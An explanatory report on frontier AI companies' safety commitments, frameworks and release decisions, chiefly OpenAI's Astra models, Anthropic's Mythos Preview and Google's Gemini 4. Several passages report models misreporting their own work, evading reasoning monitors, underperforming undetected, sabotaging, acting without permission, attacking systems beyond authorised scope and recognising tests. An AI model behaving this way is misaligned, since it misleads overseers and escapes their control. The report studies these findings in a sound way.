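Google's defence is weaker, because calling a model experimental does not make it less capable, and people outside the company could already use it. The three-week delay matters because a safety report is most useful before customers start to rely on a model, when critics can still point out a missing test.

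xAI's case shows why publication matters even when a company has done the work. If it ran the tests, it kept part of its promise, but nobody else could check the results or learn from them.

A company can also publish its report on time and still leave out the important period before release when employees are already using the model. The White House commitment on testing applied to public releases. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use".

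### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

Much of the evidence fits this suspicion. All sixteen White House signatories publish what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but only five received the point for publishing safety evaluations. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

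Signing a statement requires even less of a company. In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but Z.ai has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The most expensive promise in the Seoul text was to give up any model that a company could not make safe enough. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the same index. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in 2024 that her time at the company had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

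But cost cannot be the whole explanation. No signatory got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, though neither would cost a large technology company much. The companies that scored zero on rewards are unlikely to be running such schemes in secret, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it. A safety framework is also unlikely to have cost Mistral much more than it cost Naver or G42. Some companies may have lost interest in promises that nobody was asking about.

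Companies have also kept some expensive commitments fairly well. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires specialists and time, and OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming. They had their own reasons to do it, since they would want to find a dangerous ability before a customer did.

Companies also seem more likely to keep a promise that has a date and a visible result. Anyone could see which companies had missed the Seoul deadline, and most signatories eventually published a framework, whereas OpenAI could redefine its 20% pledge without outsiders being able to measure the difference. But a company can produce a visible result without doing much of the work behind it, as the vague thresholds show. Even in 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed only Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and Anthropic's status was based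 on its own survey answer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet each part of it. This would help distinguish the changes they made because of the commitment from those they would have made anyway. The White House Accord of September 2026 adds an outside auditor, who could check such claims against a company's internal records.

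## Do company safety frameworks bind the companies that write them?

Most safety frameworks share the same procedure. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and adds protections if a model has it. If its protections aren't good enough, the company pauses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to take this last step.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this procedure to hacking, with two thresholds called High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target after someone gives it only a goal. OpenAI deals with a possible Critical model in four steps:

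1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a real attacker might get round the refusals. They can add slower investigations by human experts.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. No test score settles this automatically.
3. OpenAI adds protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs these protections during development as well as before release.
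4. Until OpenAI has specified protections that are good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides which protections are sufficient. Whether the framework binds the company therefore depends on how much discretion the wording allows and whether anyone can overrule the people who apply it.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

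In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described its original 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. (A footnote did leave it room to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.)

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. There were sensible reasons for both changes, since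 rushed tests tend to be worse. But when a company relaxes a rule after missing it, outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons are good or bad.

The large change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and secure model weights roughly to a RAND security level designed to withstand most routine operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic writes of these recommendations in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

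Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives a different reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If a test result can force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a reassuring result. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But two weeks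 before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, answers that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. She wants independent standards that bind every developer. She points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not pay for expensive training runs if safety commitments reduced the returns.

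Critics can also cite Anthropic's own admission that the situation it fears, in which a careful company stops while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before anything had forced it to. It could instead have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation.

Karnofsky's worry is harder to answer, because a strict rule does little good if it leads companies to test less honestly. But a company could address that by letting an outsider run the tests while keeping its obligation to stop. Anthropic instead kept the decision whether to stop and promised to explain it. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside review of the report is compulsory only if an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic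 has also removed important information from the public version. Anthropic reworded that threshold in April and July 2026, and says it has been hard to define.

### When safeguards depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one.

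The framework also lets rivals influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". None of the clause's conditions apply to this judgment, so a rival's careless release could make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI having to announce anything.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader than OpenAI's and doesn't have similar conditions attached. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

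Anthropic approaches the matter from the other side and lists the circumstances in which it *will* hold back:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research | To delay as long as needed to make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match those rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
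| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is close behind | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last situation isn't in Anthropic's list, but the theory of races is mostly about it. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic's first promise works in much the same way. The second promise would suit an assurance game, in which each company is willing to be careful if the others are. But it requires strong evidence that every relevant rival is being careful, so a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it.

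These clauses can protect a careful company. Suppose four companies each block 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. The strict filters also turn away some legitimate biologists. Those biologists can now go to the fifth company, and so can terrorists. If the four companies keep their filters, they lose customers and prevent few attacks.

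The same reasoning lets the other four companies lower their standards too. Each can argue that blocking only 60% adds little danger and is still more protective than blocking 50%. If all four do this, attackers can choose from five weakly protected models. A government might then make the fifth company withdraw its model, but the other four would still be available, and OpenAI's clause doesn't specify when the company must restore its safeguards.

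The argument from rivals is also stronger for misuse than for dangers that come from the model itself. A criminal who can use a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to break out of its test environment, so it is no good reason to weaken monitoring. None of the three companies limits its clause to misuse.

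### Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The protections included classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and stronger security for the model's weights.

Anthropic's own policy more or less required the step, although the company called it precautionary. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold, and it could no longer show this for biological weapons. The framework succeeded here because it placed the burden of proof on the company, and the company accepted the result even though it had to build new systems and refuse some harmless requests.

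Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version extended that exclusion to every sophisticated insider and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway.

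That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but Anthropic met a standard it had made easier the week before, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

### Disputes over which models a rule covers

Other companies have argued that a rule did not apply to a particular model. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit wasn't meant for coding models. Google promises to run new safety tests when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, and later added that it had run further tests.

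OpenAI had a similar dispute the same month over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be rated High for hacking. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI disputed a watchdog's accusation that it had broken its own commitments and perhaps Californian law. OpenAI's framework requires protections against a High model acting on its own to be in place before the company uses the model internally on a large scale. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement was meant only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

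OpenAI's defence has limited support in the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the danger of a High model, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI could adopt its own reading and release the model without a regulator or court deciding which reading was right.

### OpenAI's ruling on GPT-6 Astra

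OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes security controls and other protections for High models but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

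OpenAI was already developing Astra when it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, the company determined that Astra had reached it.

The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and, separately, gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

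OpenAI's actions match some parts of the framework better than others:

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it had specified protections for Critical models | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and continued the rest |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated its test environments, encrypted the model's weights and monitored all of Astra's tool use |
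| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Trained Astra to refuse more attacks, added monitors that can stop a task, and limited its hacking features |
| Update the framework first (an expectation, not a promise) | Said on 18 August that it would revise the framework |

OpenAI can argue that it obeyed the instruction to halt. The framework required it to stop only until it had *specified* suitable protections, and the company announced new controls on the same day as its preliminary finding. The framework's text doesn't require OpenAI to publish a complete standard or have an outsider approve it.

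But a reader in 2025 would probably have expected more than this. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the company could write the missing standard after finding that it needed one, then continue any work that met it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days after the preliminary finding, said that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI had slowed down but not stopped, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

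The framework still seems to have changed what OpenAI did. Much of the slowdown in August followed the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have slowed down without any framework. But when OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

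OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, but withheld its most advanced hacking features from ordinary customers. Those features would go first to a small group of testers, then to defenders of computer networks through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the other safeguards may mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

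It is harder to say whether these protections reduce the risk "sufficiently", because the framework gives no figure for that. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past separate classifiers and account checks. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

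OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less reassuring. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI added on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI may well have been right to release Astra, but nobody can check the decision against a standard that the company wrote before it knew the results.

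Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, in the same month as OpenAI's slowdown, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Different models may call for different decisions, but without a shared threshold outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or its rules less demanding.

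### Who inside the company can say no?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but cannot prevent it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the framework doesn't guarantee any particular safety practice, and the group's limited power is one reason to take that conclusion seriously. The board can still reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

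The board's power may be weaker in practice than on paper. On 17 November 2023 it used a greater power when it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board then belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

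A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board and Altman had lost trust in each other, and that concerns about product safety had not caused his dismissal. The episode still shows that a board with the legal power to act may be unable to make its decision last if employees and investors side with the chief executive. Employees might react differently if a board delayed one model and explained why, especially since 1,224 staff of frontier companies asked in July 2026 for help with slowing down.

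In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release, a formal veto that the Safety Advisory Group lacks. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation is a less independent check than it might appear.

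Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the company's directors. The Trust has less power over individual models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. This exception is useful because that argument is the one most likely to lower standards.

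In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the further powers to order an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. The board must consult the Trust before changing the safety policy, but the Trust can't veto the change. Anthropic also shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and has promised not to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These employees can't block a release, but they could seriously embarrass the company by objecting to it in public.

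### After the listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to Scripps News, its market value was $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. AI shares were falling generally, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic's caution.

A public listing could make restraint harder. Investors can now respond to a delay within minutes. Employees can see how a delay affects their savings, and the events of 2023 suggest that this may influence whom they support in a dispute. Funds that bought shares for growth may push for directors who will deliver it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can tell shareholders that it has other goals, but it must still persuade someone to fund its chips.

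Listing also has one advantage for safety, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, which gives Anthropic more reason to describe its safeguards accurately. But it could respond by promising less. Companies are already cautious about what they put in legally binding documents. Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework to comply with California's law rather than submit its detailed policy.

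Within two weeks of the listing, Anthropic announced that it had paused some releases and postponed pretraining its next model, and Amodei described its delays as costly. Public shareholders have therefore not made restraint impossible. But the pretraining delay was only six weeks, and Amodei said no particular danger had prompted it. Shareholders would find a year's delay much harder to accept, especially if a careless rival were close behind, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires a delay in that case.

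## What does withholding or limiting a release achieve?

OpenAI was already holding back a finished model in February 2019. GPT-2 had learned from about eight million web pages to continue any opening text, and its best passages read as though a person had written them. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news stories, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore released the model in four sizes over nearly nine months, starting with the smallest. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a model with more of them is usually more capable.)

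| Parameters | Public release | Wait after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | None |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Under 3 months |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6 months |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | Nearly 9 months |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University found that readers rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI saw some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam, but in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

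By then the full model was no longer exclusive to OpenAI. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work. Withholding the largest model therefore delayed public access to a model like it by about six months, and the last eleven weeks of waiting achieved very little.

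OpenAI's researchers concluded that the staged release gave them time to study the risks, and pointed out that other developers had copied the approach. Critics, including the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of stirring up fear while preventing academics from checking its results. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that publishing was safer, since others could build the model anyway and researchers needed access to it to learn how to detect its output.

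The lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. But no wave of misuse is known to have followed the full release either, so the second explanation seems more likely.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic cited a more concrete danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

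Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the new members supplied power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

The first partners found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 400 of these and 1,600 less serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

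Outsiders could not check the total of ten thousand flaws because Anthropic released only totals and a few examples. It withheld the other details because software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, to give users time to install the repair.

The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. The model therefore overrated the severity of flaws quite often but rarely flagged one that didn't exist. If the remaining reports are similarly accurate, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total.

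Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers may have patched flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also admits that it was adding to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

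The Cloud Security Alliance gives a lower figure of about 6% (97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws). It treats all 1,596 as serious, but Anthropic counted only 530 as serious, so the rest must be less severe and probably less urgent.

There was little time to fix the flaws. If Anthropic sent all 530 reports in the first six weeks or so after it announced the programme, then at that rate it would need roughly another nine months just to report the remaining serious flaws it had probably already found. Maintainers would then have to write the patches, and users would have to install them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and said they might release them without adequate safeguards.

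At least one rival was quicker. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking. Anthropic also released a version of its withheld model after some months, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. Mythos.one describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as a less restricted configuration of a generally available model, and says users can get it through Glasswing.

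These later releases came with safeguards, so attackers did not necessarily gain everything that Glasswing's members had. The safeguards could also explain much of the delay. On 2 June Anthropic said that it did not have protections good enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

Restricting Mythos Preview through Glasswing gave defenders time to use the model while attackers did not have it. A general release would also have given defenders the model, and weaker models were already on sale. Claude Security customers used one of these weaker models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how many attacks it prevented, which nobody knows.

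### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind programme

Google took a similar approach when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Through its Fairwind programme, it offered selected defenders a version without the usual restrictions on hacking, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google vets each organisation, allows only approved teams to use the model, and forbids members to share or resell access, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains.

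The security company Wiz used Argon to scan public infrastructure for free. The model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. It may have had good reason to withhold these details, but one example is not enough to compare with the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's report.

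The head start was also shorter than Glasswing's. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, built on Argon, on 28 October, according to *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. It released two more models adapted from Carbon on 12 and 18 November, and ordinary paying subscribers could use the second, Gemini 4 Neon.

Fairwind's members therefore had at most about four weeks before Google sold a closely related model more widely. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so a well-staffed software company could fix a lot in four weeks. A hospital that has to test each update before installing it might not finish in time. As with Mythos, though, attackers who bought the later models would have to get past Google's safeguards.

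### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

OpenAI went further on 28 September and scrapped a release. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. But the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

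Here OpenAI was worried that the model would harm the people using it, whereas the developers of GPT-2 and Mythos were mainly worried about misuse. This also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, since a business has little use for an assistant that misreports its own work.

The fault seems to have come partly from an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on a hard task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Such persistence is useful when a model faces a bug in a program, but dangerous when it faces a limit that somebody set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get the balance right.

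Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably reduced risk by less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI avoided only the extra danger of the new version. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and it also had trouble staying within its limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model attacked software suppliers without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was off limits.

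AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. Even so, OpenAI's test of whether the two models would cheat on hacking tasks had ranked them in the opposite order. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere.

Shortly after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's abilities at about a fifth of the price, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. In a test of whether models try to get round warnings, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 23.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model it replaced and 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI seems to have judged each new model against its predecessor rather than a fixed standard, holding back the one that was worse and releasing the one that was better.

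### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it scrapped the earlier version. It had also resumed training its most capable models after a pause, this time without giving them internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI appears to have fixed only part of the problem in the new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model, it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved the model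 in those seven weeks.

Some other results were worse. The new model was less resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), so OpenAI adjusted which risky requests the model refuses. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores should worry people if the model recognises tests more often, because it may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

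OpenAI relied partly on stronger protections around the model. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and planned to offer the version with fewer restrictions on hacking only to a small, separately approved group. These measures could make GPT-6.2 Astra safer to use than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, even if the two models behaved alike.

Outside organisations tested some of what a malicious person could do with the model. AISI and the security company Irregular tested its hacking, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested its knowledge of biology. Sequitur found large improvements in biology, whereas OpenAI's own tests showed little progress. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the behaviour that had led OpenAI to shelve the model's predecessor came from OpenAI's own tests.

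Waiting left OpenAI without a new flagship during almost exactly the period, 30 September to 18 November, in which Google released all four of its Gemini 4 models. 字母榜 reports that some users then found GPT-6.2 Astra too cautious and hard to direct, and that some talked of switching to Gemini. Complaints on social media are poor evidence of lost sales, but they show how a more careful product can send customers to a rival.

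### How much time does withholding buy?

A rival's model with good safeguards does not end the benefit of withholding, but an open-weight model of the same ability nearly does.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months. If these gaps applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have expected an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. Four to seven months is a reasonable first guess at how long a company can keep a new hacking ability away from criminals.

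But the guess could be wrong in either direction. Developers often catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, which they cannot do if the model is not on sale, so a withheld model might take longer to copy than a publicly available one. But if a rival is already working on something similar, it has begun catching up before the public announcement.

Epoch's figure also measures models' general ability. An open-weight model could match the frontier on average and still lack a particular skill, such as planning a long attack without help. AISI's figure is more useful for assessing hacking ability but of little use for biology, where a dangerous model might need different training data and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

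How much a delay helps also depends on the danger. Four months is long enough to write and distribute many software patches, but not to develop and manufacture a vaccine against a new disease or to get every supplier of made-to-order DNA to screen its customers. Withholding a model that could help with a biological weapon may still be right, mostly because each month without an attack is valuable in itself.

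The time competitors need to copy a withheld model hardly matters if the model acts against its developer's instructions, because that danger begins on the developer's own computers.

### What a release decision leaves out

Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google's staff had relied on Argon for several weeks before the company announced it, many of them for their hardest coding and research problems. Google also planned to give its internal teams the version without restrictions on hacking. If the main worry is that AI will speed up the development of more dangerous AI, a restricted release still leaves full access with the users who matter most, the company's own staff.

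OpenAI dealt with internal use separately, with an alignment test that can block Astra and similar models before the company uses them internally. Safeguards on public products also do not protect anyone from a model still in testing. OpenAI said the protections on its products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that carried it out were in an internal test.

A restricted model can also be stolen. A model that only 200 organisations may use is more valuable to a thief than one that anyone can buy, and every new member adds accounts that an attacker could take over. Anthropic requires Glasswing's members to meet its security standards before they get access. The programme also produced a list worth stealing, which in May contained 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to the people who could fix them.

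Restricted access also lets a company decide whom to protect first. Anthropic's choices are defensible, since fixing software that millions of people use helps many organisations without access to the model. But Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyberdefence tools, and Glasswing had room for about 200. A small software company outside the programme had to wait, while a larger competitor might be using Mythos to improve its product.

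Commercial interests can also affect the order of access. Google put paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers next in line for Argon, after Fairwind's members. This is a normal way to sell a product, but there is no particular reason to think that the people who pay most are the safest users or the ones most in need of protection.

Governments sometimes influence whether a company limits a release. OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request. It told officials which partners were taking part, but still ran the preview itself.

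## What did the training pauses and delays of 2026 achieve?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test, so limiting customers' access to the model would not have stopped them. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to this kind of danger by pausing or postponing parts of their training.

### How models did harm before release

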